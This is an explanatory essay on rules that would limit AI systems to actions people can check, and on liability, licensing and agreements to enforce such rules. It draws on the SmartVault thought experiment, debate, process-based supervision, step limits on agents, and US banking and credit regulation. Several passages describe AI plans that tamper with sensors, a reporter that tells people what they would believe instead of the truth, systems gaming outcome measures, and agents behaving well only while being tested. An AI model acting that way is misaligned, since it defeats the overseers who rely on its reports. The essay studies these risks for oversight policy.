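# Agreements, liability and licensing to keep AI to actions people can check

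## What is a verifiable-only rule, and why would one developer's restraint not be enough?

A verifiable-only rule allows AI systems to take only checkable actions. An action is checkable when a competent person can establish its consequences well enough to approve or reject it, without taking the AI's word for them. A transfer between two bank accounts is usually checkable, but a long rewrite of the software that runs a power grid may not be if the AI that wrote it models the grid better than any engineer. Unchecked deployment means letting an AI act when nobody has checked the consequences or nobody can.

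The verifiable-only rule is an idea in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. It lets people veto an AI system's actions and understand what they are vetoing, even when the system outperforms them. But a developer who follows the rule gives up the benefits of actions people can't check, which a rival can still get by ignoring it.

### The diamond and the camera

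The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, illustrated the underlying problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge*). The building holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving parts that can stop even a sophisticated robbery if someone operates them in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, and so puts an AI in control of it.

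The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, so the AI can search through many more plans than people could watch. The AI then carries out the plan that scores best.

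Some plans are simple enough for the owner to follow, such as shutting a door and sounding an alarm. Many are far too complicated, so the owner can judge them only by the predicted video. But a complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. This can happen without any ill will from the AI, because the search selects plans by how good the video looks, and a faked video looks as good as a real one.

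More cameras and more attentive people would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might get around any given set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous and unstable for an owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### Asking the AI, or refusing the plan

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to get the AI to report what it has worked out, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a doctored camera, it must use information about the doctoring somewhere in its computation. An owner who could get the AI to say honestly whether the diamond is still on the pedestal could reject the bad plans without understanding how any of them worked.

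The obvious method is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. People are right about what happened in the training scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the owner needs help.

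Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs, such as having a human operator try to fool other people and then label the scenes truthfully, or having AI assistants help the labellers understand more. For each repair, they construct a case in which training could still produce the dishonest reporter. These worst-case arguments do not show that the simple method would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A reporter proven to be honest would remove much of the need for a verifiable-only rule, but without that proof, people would have to take its answers on trust, like any other claim the AI makes.

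The other response is for the owner to run only the plans that people can follow, which amounts to a verifiable-only rule for a single building. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they object that others may not show the same restraint. Choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences might work very well. In that case, they write, "there may be strong incentives for someone to build such AI systems", and somebody may deploy them despite the danger and other people's efforts to prevent it.

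This argument is conditional, and its strength depends on the size of the advantage. It also reflects the three researchers' goal of finding a training method that needs little more computing power than the unsafe alternative, so that no developer would have to hold back. A refusal by all the main developers would not meet that goal, but it could still work if they gave up little and something held them to it.

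They also don't treat refusal as eccentric. They say optimists in the field hope that people might, for a time, train only weaker AIs on tasks that break down into pieces a person can understand, and use those AIs to reach a safer position. That is close to a temporary verifiable-only rule. But they had found nobody willing to defend indefinite ignorance. Their example is people continuing to trust an AI-built factory in Tanzania that is so complicated they cannot tell whether it is making drones to kill them.

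### What refusal gives up

In an interview released in October 2018 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Christiano described what people give up by rejecting AI proposals they do not understand. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no one can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can reject it because they do not understand it. Rejecting it, he said, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

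In this example, the AI's design may be better because it rests on physics that people have not mastered, which is also why they cannot assess it. A rule that screens out such designs will lose some of the most valuable ones along with the dangerous ones. Christiano added that the choice could arise long before AI matches people in every domain, since it may be far ahead in some while still behind in others.

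"Permanently" is too strong if people get better at checking. Christiano was introducing one way to do that, called debate, in which a second AI attacks the first one's design, the first replies, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge needs to follow only the point in dispute. Christiano was unsure how well this would work when the judge knows much less than the AIs. He found it intimidating to imagine a clever judge who knows no calculus deciding between two quantum physicists who disagree about an accelerator experiment, and said people do not have a good record of settling disputes across very large gaps in expertise. Still, if methods like this work even in part, people could check more actions as the methods improve, and a verifiable-only rule would forbid fewer useful ones.

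### Forecasts, results and reasons

"Checking" an AI's accelerator design could mean three things. Before construction, a physicist could examine the design's predicted consequences, such as the beam energy the machine should reach and the radiation it should give off. Once the machine is running, the physicist could examine its results. The physicist could also examine the AI's reasoning, such as its argument for where to place the magnets.

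Of these, the reasoning is the one people can sometimes do without. The vault's owner does not need to know why a plan works if there is an independent way to establish that the diamond will stay where it is. Understanding the argument is one way to know this, and for the accelerator it may be the only way. But a persuasive argument can be wrong. Christiano's main worry about debate was that it might favour answers that are easy to defend over accurate ones.

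A veto is useful only before an action, so people have to base it on the action's predicted consequences. But a prediction helps only if someone other than the AI can confirm it. In the vault example, the prediction is a video made by the AI's own predictor, and even a perfectly accurate video leaves out whatever the camera will miss.

Results can also mislead, although they look like the most solid evidence of the three. The camera that misleads the owner in the forecast will do so again the next morning, when the real footage shows a diamond but the pedestal holds a fake. Christiano made a related point to 80,000 Hours. He saw serious safety concerns in having an AI run a company and rewarding it for high profits without caring how it decides. The same rise in profits can come from a better product or from a fraud that no auditor has found yet. He wanted overseers to approve a decision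 because they understood why it was good, not merely because it had turned out well.

A long run of good results is a reason to trust further plans of the same kind. But it is weak evidence about the first plan that exploits something people do not know, just as a reporter's perfect record on easy scenes is weak evidence about hard ones. Some results also appear only after the harm can no longer be undone. So a good-looking result does not make an action checkable. People need a source of information that the action could not have corrupted, and they need it while they can still reject the action.

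### One developer on its own

A developer could adopt the rule on its own, but it would then have to pay for the checking and give up designs that nobody can assess, while its rivals could still use them. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because nobody can go slowly when others aren't. This pressure isn't limited to arms races, since even in peacetime whoever advances faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. He guessed that without any competition the problem might still be a third as large, because people would want the benefits soon.

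Christiano also doubted that the leading developer could be very patient. A company ten years ahead could turn down every plan it did not understand, but he thought it much more likely that the leader would be working in a world already full of AI that was almost as good.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its own rules for this kind of reason. Earlier versions of its safety policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, but a rewrite in February 2026 dropped that promise. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is worse for all. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It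 now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally.

The policy covers catastrophic risk in general and does not test whether actions can be checked, but the predicament is the same. The argument also suits a company that earns money by continuing, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second justification, which may matter more for a verifiable-only rule. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A developer that polices its own verifiable-only rule would have a similar reason to call a doubtful action checkable.

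A company does sometimes hold back on its own. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it, and in November it did so. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January. It also set a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" eleven days after the company's stock market debut.

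The pause delayed training by only six weeks, with a possible extension, and smaller research projects continued inside the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). UA.News also reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures by single companies insufficient and wants a law under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. He had already warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

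### What would have to bind the others

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. For it to support a verifiable-only rule, the damages a company could expect to pay for unchecked deployment would have to exceed what it could expect to earn. That requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the AI's action and find a defendant with enough money. The vault's owner has no reason to sue, because the screen still shows the diamond in place.

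Licensing is a legal requirement to get permission before acting, with the burden of proof on the applicant, so it can apply before any harm occurs. The regulator would have to distinguish checkable actions from uncheckable ones, perhaps with less expertise than the company applying. Licensing would also have to cover internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its AI systems, including unreleased models. Anthropic favours a broadly similar approach for the industry's most capable models, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

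An agreement is a mutual promise between companies or states to follow the same rule. It can apply across borders, where no single court or regulator has authority over everyone. Its weakness is defection, in which one party breaks the rule for private gain while the others keep it. The parties would need a way to check whether each of them obeys, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from defecting. Anthropic has already made some commitments that apply only in scenarios where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

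## Where could the line between checkable and uncheckable actions be drawn?

A regulator could not enforce the current definition of a checkable action, because two honest people could disagree about whether someone has established the action's consequences "well enough". A law or an agreement would need a test that an outsider can apply, such as a count of steps or a record of who reviewed what. At least seven such tests are possible, and each would allow some actions that nobody can assess and block some that people can assess.

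### Four cases

Three invented cases and a real one help to compare the tests. In the first, an AI proposes a forty-line change to a company's payroll software, and an engineer reads it before it goes live. In the second, an AI designs a protein to attach to a particular molecule, and a laboratory makes a small amount and tests whether it attaches. In the third, an AI draws up a ten-year plan for a steelmaker, including which plants to build or close and how much to borrow.

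The real case is a mathematical proof from November 2026, in which an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. Someone walking along the edges of a cube needs at most three edges to get from any corner to any other. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that for any such shape, the number of edges needed is never more than the faces minus the dimensions. Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs 5% more than that, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial formula in those two numbers would always give enough edges, and the model's proof shows that none does.

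By the end of November, nobody had worked through the 57-page proof, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). But the proof checker Lean had accepted it. Lean tests whether every line of a formally written proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so the result is secure even if few people can follow the argument. Cases like this may become common. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

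### Predicting, measuring and following the reasoning

Under a prediction test, an action is checkable if a reviewer can say in advance what it will do. A regulator could require reviewers to record their forecasts and later compare them with what happened. For example, an engineer reviewing a payroll change might write that it will raise overtime pay for night workers and do nothing else. If such forecasts had a good record, the regulator would allow similar changes.

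That record covers only the effects somebody thought to look for. A change that also copied bank details to an outside server could pass the test for months. The test also fails if the reviewer gets the forecast from the AI, as the vault's owner did from the predicted video. And it would block experiments, which people run to learn things they can't predict. No biologist can be sure that a new protein will attach to its target. A sensible version would require people to establish only the limits of what could happen. The biologist would then need to show that a tiny amount of the protein in a sealed tube can do little harm, whether or not it works.

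Under a measurement test, an action would instead count as checkable if people can see its results before serious harm could occur. The regulator would look at the test data and who controls the instruments. The protein does well because a laboratory can measure binding long before any patient takes a drug. But a test tube won't show whether the protein sets off a dangerous immune reaction, so a company could pass without measuring that risk. The steelmaker's plan fails because most of its results arrive after the company has spent the money.

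Some well-understood projects would fail this test too. Ought, a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not try it out in its final position before launch, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

A reasoning test is based on that kind of confidence and requires that a person be able to review each step of the AI's argument. The regulator would see a list of steps with a reviewer's verdict on each. The payroll change passes easily. The Hirsch disproof fails if the reviewer has to be human, although its conclusion is more certain than almost anything else an AI produces. The protein may also fail because the AI may have no explanation a biologist can follow, even though the laboratory can measure the result.

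The reasoning test can also pass actions it should fail, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the decision. An AI could choose the site of a steel plant by a calculation nobody understands and then give plausible reasons about wages and rail links.

### Supervising process and supervising outcomes

Ought uses a similar distinction to place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole and judge it by its final results. They build a process-based system by breaking a task into parts that people can understand and supervising the reasoning in each part. Ought credits the idea mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

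One of its examples, an AI adviser for business decisions, resembles the steelmaker's case. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, while a process-based one would learn to imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor, aided by AI tools, before the results were known. Outcome-based training may not even be practical for a ten-year plan. Ought describes collecting outcome data for such long tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Like Christiano, Ought worries about rewarding good results alone, and it expects that capable systems would eventually game the measure.

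Ought also describes a mixed version, which would be hard for a regulator to classify. Supervisors screen the options, and a model then predicts which acceptable option will do best in the long run. If there are three options, the supervisors have in effect approved whichever one the model picks. But if there are a million, the model might pick the one plan that exploits something they overlooked, much as the vault's AI could search for the most convincing video. The regulator would need to know how many options the system searched and how it chose among them, as well as whether someone approved the result.

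The distinction between outcome-trained and process-trained AI is about how developers build and train a system, so it doesn't determine whether people can check a particular action. An engineer can completely understand a code change written by an outcome-trained AI, and reviewers can still miss a process-trained AI's mistake.

Process-based systems may also be hard to keep process-based. Ought concedes that training a whole system for one measured result can almost always improve that result, and that the parts soon stop making sense on their own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones. Ought hopes that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made it harder to understand. A reader of its post asked why operators under strong pressure to improve results would keep that safeguard. Another reader answered that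 a system tuned only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which its operators would want to avoid. This gives a company a reason to prevent failures that would hurt it, but less reason to prevent harm to others. Ought suggests that future laws might strengthen the position of process-based systems.

### Undoing the action, listing the field and counting the cost

An undo test would allow any action that people can reverse. The regulator could ask the company to demonstrate this by making the change and then restoring the earlier state. The engineer could bring back the old payroll software in minutes but could not recover bank details that had already left the company. Being able to reverse an action limits the harm from mistakes, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the action. People have to notice a problem before they can undo it, so a slow fraud might pass the test.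 The test would also block irreversible actions that people understand well, such as publishing a correct proof or demolishing an empty warehouse.

A regulator could also list the fields in which AI may or may not act. Such a list is easy to apply because the regulator needs to know only what the company uses the AI for, but it is crude. "Software" covers both the payroll change and a rewrite of a power grid's controls. A ban on using AI in biology would stop the laboratory from testing a harmless protein, and a list that covered only physical dangers would not cover the steelmaker's plan.

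The cost test would treat an action as checkable if checking it costs less than the action is worth. The regulator would compare the reviewer's hours and fees with the company's estimate of the benefit. If the payroll change would save $200 and the engineer's time would cost $300, the change would fail the test, although the engineer could easily check it. The steelmaker's plan would pass if the company expected to earn $2 billion from it and spent $20 million on consultants, even if no consultant could establish the price of steel nine years from now.

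The comparison shows whether a check is worth its cost to a company, but not whether checking is possible. It also leaves out harm to other people. If a check has a 1% chance of preventing $1 million of damage to others, it is worth up to $10,000 to them, even if the action earns the company very little.

### Limiting how long an AI acts alone

A limit on autonomy would let an AI take a set number of steps, or act for a set number of hours, before a person has to intervene. A regulator could read either number from a log. Hours are simpler to record, but a fast system can do far more in an hour than a slow one.

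In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) developed a version based on steps. Osogami wanted an alternative to rules based on how much computation was used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵-operation threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Those rules miss abilities that an AI agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) gains from computation during planning.

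Osogami proposes judging an agent's actions as a sequence. The proposal assumes that developers can exclude actions that are harmful on their own, because they decide which actions an agent may take. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or writing a document, are harmless in normal conditions, but a long series of them can change the conditions until a normally safe action becomes dangerous. Regulators would struggle to judge each action by the state of the world at the time, because nobody knows which features of the world would warn of a catastrophe.

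The simplest form of the rule limits only how many actions an agent can take in a row. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk, regulators may allow T actions, on the assumption that one more adds only a little risk. With good evidence about sequences of 49 actions, an agent could take 50 and would then have to stop or continue under careful human supervision. If experience with 50 also turned out well enough, the limit could rise to 51. Developers could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as instructions to other software, and not each word of the agent's internal reasoning.

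A developer would give the regulator a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and how to measure it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions, which Osogami calls an action graph. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

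The weak point is the evidence that testing can provide. With 100 possible actions, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of ten actions, too many for anyone to test. Osogami acknowledges that agents may recognise a test and behave well during it, or behave well until a chosen date. A harmful plan that needs 50 actions may also show no sign of harm in the first 49.

A developer could also abuse the count by writing a script that makes a thousand changes and counting each run as one action, though the regulator could reject that definition. Osogami adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if its range of actions is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Read strictly, this would rule out agents that can write and run arbitrary code.

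Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. The proposal limits unchecked deployment, but it does not require anyone to understand the actions within that limit, so it does not show that they are checkable. In a rule that allows only verifiable actions, its best use may be to set how often a person has to check.

### How the four cases fare

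| Test | Payroll code change | Hirsch disproof | Protein in a laboratory | Ten-year steel plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can predict the consequences | Usually passes | Passes for the truth of the result, not for its later uses | Passes only if limits on the possible harm are enough | Fails beyond the first few years |
| People can measure results before serious harm | Passes in a test copy | Passes, since Lean accepts or rejects it | Passes for binding, not for effects in patients | Fails for most results |
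| A person can review each reasoning step | Passes | Fails for nearly everyone | May fail | May pass on paper |
| People can undo the action | Mostly passes | Fails after publication | Passes if the sample stays contained | Fails once building is well under way |
| The AI acts alone for few steps or hours | Passes | Passes only if reasoning steps don't count | Passes | Passes if people carry it out |
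| The field is on a permitted list | Passes if software is listed | Passes if mathematics is listed | Fails if the list excludes biology | Passes if business planning is listed |
| Checking costs less than the action is worth | Depends on the saving | Passes if the result is worth the cost of running Lean | Passes if the protein is valuable | Passes, however poor the check |

The steel plan does best on autonomy, field and cost, which are among the easiest tests to apply. It does worst on prediction and measurement, which come closest to testing whether anyone knows what will happen. A workable rule would probably have to start with prediction and measurement, require a source of information that the AI does not control, and then use step limits and reversibility to contain the effects of whatever the reviewers miss.

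One US regulator already combines several tests. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for judging how banks use AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners classify risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. It notes that a simple program with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

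The framework also scores whether people can reverse a decision and explain it, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the framework sorts uses into four tiers but doesn't mandate a scoring formula or fix the controls for each tier. That flexibility suits an examiner who knows the bank better than it would suit an agreement between rivals, since each rival would want to know that the others are held to the same line.

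### Checkable steps in an uncheckable plan

Lean can check a proof line by line because valid steps from true starting points always lead to a true conclusion, but a series of actions that are each safe can still lead to an unsafe outcome.

Suppose the steelmaker's AI submits its plan as 200 separate decisions. A lawyer reviews each contract, an engineer reviews each plant and a banker reviews each loan. Every loan looks affordable, and each plant makes sense if the others go ahead. Yet the company may end up with debts that it can repay only if steel prices stay high for a decade, and none of the reviewers was responsible for noticing this.

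Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each of 1,000 decisions has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden serious error, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Reviewing each decision more carefully would reduce that figure, but it would not solve the steelmaker's debt problem, because no single decision in that case contains an error.

Someone therefore has to check how the parts fit together, as the telescope's engineers did. Ought treats dividing up a task as a task itself, so a reviewer could assess the division too. This will work only if the parts affect each other in few enough ways for a person to follow. A rule could require the AI to submit the whole plan before the first step, show which decisions depend on others, and get new approval for any change to the plan.

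A company could get around that by never writing an overall plan and letting the AI propose one decision at a time. The reviewer would then need to track running totals, such as the company's debt after each new loan, and have the power to stop a series of decisions that each looked fine when it was made.

### Who does the checking

Whether an action is checkable depends on the reviewer and their tools. The payroll change may be clear to the engineer who built the system but baffling to one who joined last week. Few people can verify the Hirsch disproof by reading it, but many more could run Lean and read the statement it has verified.

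They would still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. OpenAI had earlier released an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. So the result was probably correct, but the Lean version verified a different argument from the one in the paper.

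Lean is at least independent of the AI under review, and it rejects invalid arguments however persuasive they are. An AI assistant that summarises another AI's steel plan may not be independent and may be persuaded by an invalid argument, especially if both are copies of the same model.

A regulator could allow an action if any qualified person in the world could check it, but then a company without such a person could go ahead. If the company's own reviewer had to be able to check it, large companies would have an advantage because they can hire more specialists, and companies would have a reason to choose reviewers who rarely object. The regulator could reduce both problems by setting qualifications for each kind of action and requiring a named reviewer who meets them, though even a qualified reviewer may do the job badly.

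### Advice that a person carries out

The steelmaker's AI only writes a plan. The directors vote on it, and people sign the contracts. If a verifiable-only rule covers only what an AI does itself, it doesn't apply to the plan, even if no director can explain why the plan closes one plant and keeps another. Osogami gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a legal team filed a court document citing cases that the team believed were real but ChatGPT had made up.

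The OCC's framework lowers the risk rating when a person takes part, but it still takes the AI's role into account. According to Legal 500, the framework puts real-time credit decisions in its top risk tier and AI-assisted underwriting, the assessment of a borrower's risk, in the next tier down. US law also exempts some medical software from device regulation, partly because a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

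A rule could close the gap by counting advice as an AI action whenever the person who follows it has to take the AI's word for the consequences. To test this, an inspector might ask the directors to defend the steel plan without the AI's help. But long before AI, companies approved ten-year plans based on forecasts that nobody could confirm, so a strict rule might block an AI's plan while allowing a worse one from a consultant.

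There is a case for treating an AI differently from a consultant, because a consultant compares only a handful of plans, while an AI may have searched millions for the one that looks best to the directors. This argument is weaker for an AI that proposes only a few options and shows how it reached them.

### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

US lending law avoids the gap by attaching a duty to the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official commentary on the notice rules, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors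 the lender actually considered or scored. If an applicant passes an automated score but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

Lenders that use a simple scoring system can find the reasons for rejecting an applicant by subtraction. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 30 points for income and 20 for length of residence, and a rejected applicant has 25 and 5. The applicant is 5 points short on income and 15 short on length of residence, so length of residence is the main reason.

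A complex algorithm may have no separate points to subtract, because the effect of income could depend on debts, savings and payment history all at once. Lenders can use other methods to approximate the reasons afterwards. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that a lender must be able to confirm that these approximations are accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. It concluded that the law does not permit lenders to use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. This came close to banning credit refusals that nobody can explain.

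The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It withdrew 66 other guidance documents at the same time. The agency did not dispute their content and planned to review whether to reinstate some of them, according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

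The duty survived because the circular only interpreted it. The CFPB later revised other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list refusal notices among the core changes. In August 2026, the CFPB's commentary still required accurate reasons and made no exception for algorithms. But the agency no longer states explicitly that lenders may not use an algorithm they cannot explain.

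Lenders can meet this duty without describing how or why a factor counted against someone, because the CFPB does not require that. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, or "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The applicant learns which factor mattered, but not whether it should have, and has to trust the lender about what the algorithm used.

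From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help if the AI had the wrong income figure, but it may not if the figures were right and the AI reasoned badly from them.

The federal duty also applies to one applicant at a time, so even a thousand accurate notices may not reveal that an algorithm turns down one group far more often than another. The July 2026 revision made such patterns harder to challenge by removing liability under Regulation B for unintended unequal effects, although Mondaq notes that it did not change state laws or the separate federal housing law. Better Markets, a financial watchdog group, argues that the OCC's new framework neglects fair-lending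 risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does score whether a bank can trace an AI's output to reasons suitable for a refusal notice, but it creates no new requirements.

The duty to give reasons also applies only after the lender has decided, and mainly when it refuses a loan. A lender does not have to explain why it approved a loan, even if its algorithm approves thousands that will all go bad in the same recession.

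## What does a developer gain by deploying AI that no one can check?

A lender that uses only algorithms it can explain may earn less than a rival whose more complicated algorithm predicts defaults better. Many companies might accept slightly lower profits to follow a rule that allows only AI whose actions people can check. Much lower profits would give them a reason to look for ways around the rule, especially if other people would bear most of the harm when something went wrong.

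### Why checking becomes the expensive part

AI makes work cheaper much faster than it makes checking cheaper, according to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of checking depends on people:

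cost of checking = expert's wage × waiting time ÷ expert's experience

The waiting time is how long it takes before anyone can see whether the work was right. The model counts all of it, even if the expert can read the work in an hour, because someone has to answer for the result until the wait is over. Suppose the effects of a payroll change take a day to appear and those of a steelmaker's plan take ten years. If the same expert checks both, the formula makes the plan cost about 3,650 times as much to check.

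Hiring a more experienced expert may not make it cheaper to check an AI's work. Experts can often foresee a result without waiting for it, which saves time, but they also charge more. If someone with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much.

In the model, a firm uses AI for a task when that costs less than paying a person, and it limits how much it will spend on checking the task. Some tasks, such as writing short pieces of code, are cheap to automate and cheap to check. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but cost more to check than the firm will pay. More computing power adds tasks to this group because it makes automation cheaper without making the experts who check the work any faster.

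Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting risk with a short formula:

X = (1 − alignment) × (1 − checked share) × number of agents

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the AI agents follow people's intentions. The checked share is the part of their work that people can afford to check. The risk, X, is (1 − alignment) × (1 − checked share) × the number of agents. With an alignment of 0.9, a checked share of 0.4 and 1,000 agents, X is 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 60. This risk is unpriced to the extent that the firm running the agents doesn't pay for it.

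Unpriced risk can grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose the firm expands to 10,000 agents but keeps the same checkers, who can still check the work of only 400 agents. The checked share drops to 0.04 and X rises to 960, so the unpriced risk grows sixteenfold while the number of agents grows tenfold.

The formula gives a number of agents, not a sum of money or a count of accidents, so an agent that drafts emails counts as much as one that controls a power station. It also leaves out any harm that checkers miss, because it assumes that checked work does no harm.

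### How much checking a firm will pay for

The firm chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking them. It tries to make its profit as large as possible:

profit = revenue − checking costs − computing costs − (price of risk × X)

The price of risk is what each unit of X costs the firm itself, through damages, insurance premiums, fines or harm to its reputation. Suppose the price is $10,000 and the firm could raise its checked share from 0.4 to 0.5. X would fall from 60 to 50, saving the firm $100,000, so it would pay up to that amount for the extra checking. If the price were $1,000, it would pay at most $10,000. If the price were zero, it would save nothing, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that spending on checking would fall to the lowest feasible level.

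That conclusion depends on a simplification that leaves out revenue. In the full profit equation, revenue can rise with the share of work that is checked, for instance because checked work is more useful to customers. But when the three economists work out how much a firm will spend on checking, they hold the number of agents fixed and consider only the cost of checking and the cost of the risk. A firm whose customers paid more for checked work would have a reason to check even if it never paid for harm to others.

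Most of the model consists of assumptions. Catalini and colleagues chose the shapes of the cost formulas rather than estimating them from data. They have no measurements of alignment or of the checked share in any industry, and they leave the full mathematical treatment of the firm's decision to a later version of the paper. They claim that the gap between automation and checking will widen because companies can buy computing power in bulk, while human experience takes years to build. This claim is plausible for business plans but wrong for some other work, such as the Hirsch disproof, which Lean made easy to check.

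The model is still useful for isolating one reason a firm might deploy AI that no one can check, which is that someone else bears the loss when it goes wrong. In the model, this is an ordinary business decision that a sensible firm could make without malice or misunderstanding.

### A $10 million choice

Suppose a firm can run an AI service in two ways. If it deploys the AI unchecked, it earns $10 million a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm to other people. If it allows only actions that people can check, and pays people to check them, it earns $6 million a year.

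The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. If the firm bears none of it, it earns $4 million a year more by deploying without checking. If it bears 30%, it expects to pay $3 million and keep $7 million, which is still more than the $6 million it would earn with checking. At 40%, it expects to keep $6 million either way. The firm therefore chooses unchecked deployment unless it bears more than 40% of the expected harm.

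For the firm and everyone else combined, unchecked deployment has no net value, because the $10 million gain is offset by $10 million of expected harm. Checked deployment is worth $6 million, assuming it causes no harm.

The firm would probably not learn this from its own experience. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and if it did, it would have earned $40 million more than a careful firm. Its managers could then point to the clean record as evidence that checking is a waste of money.

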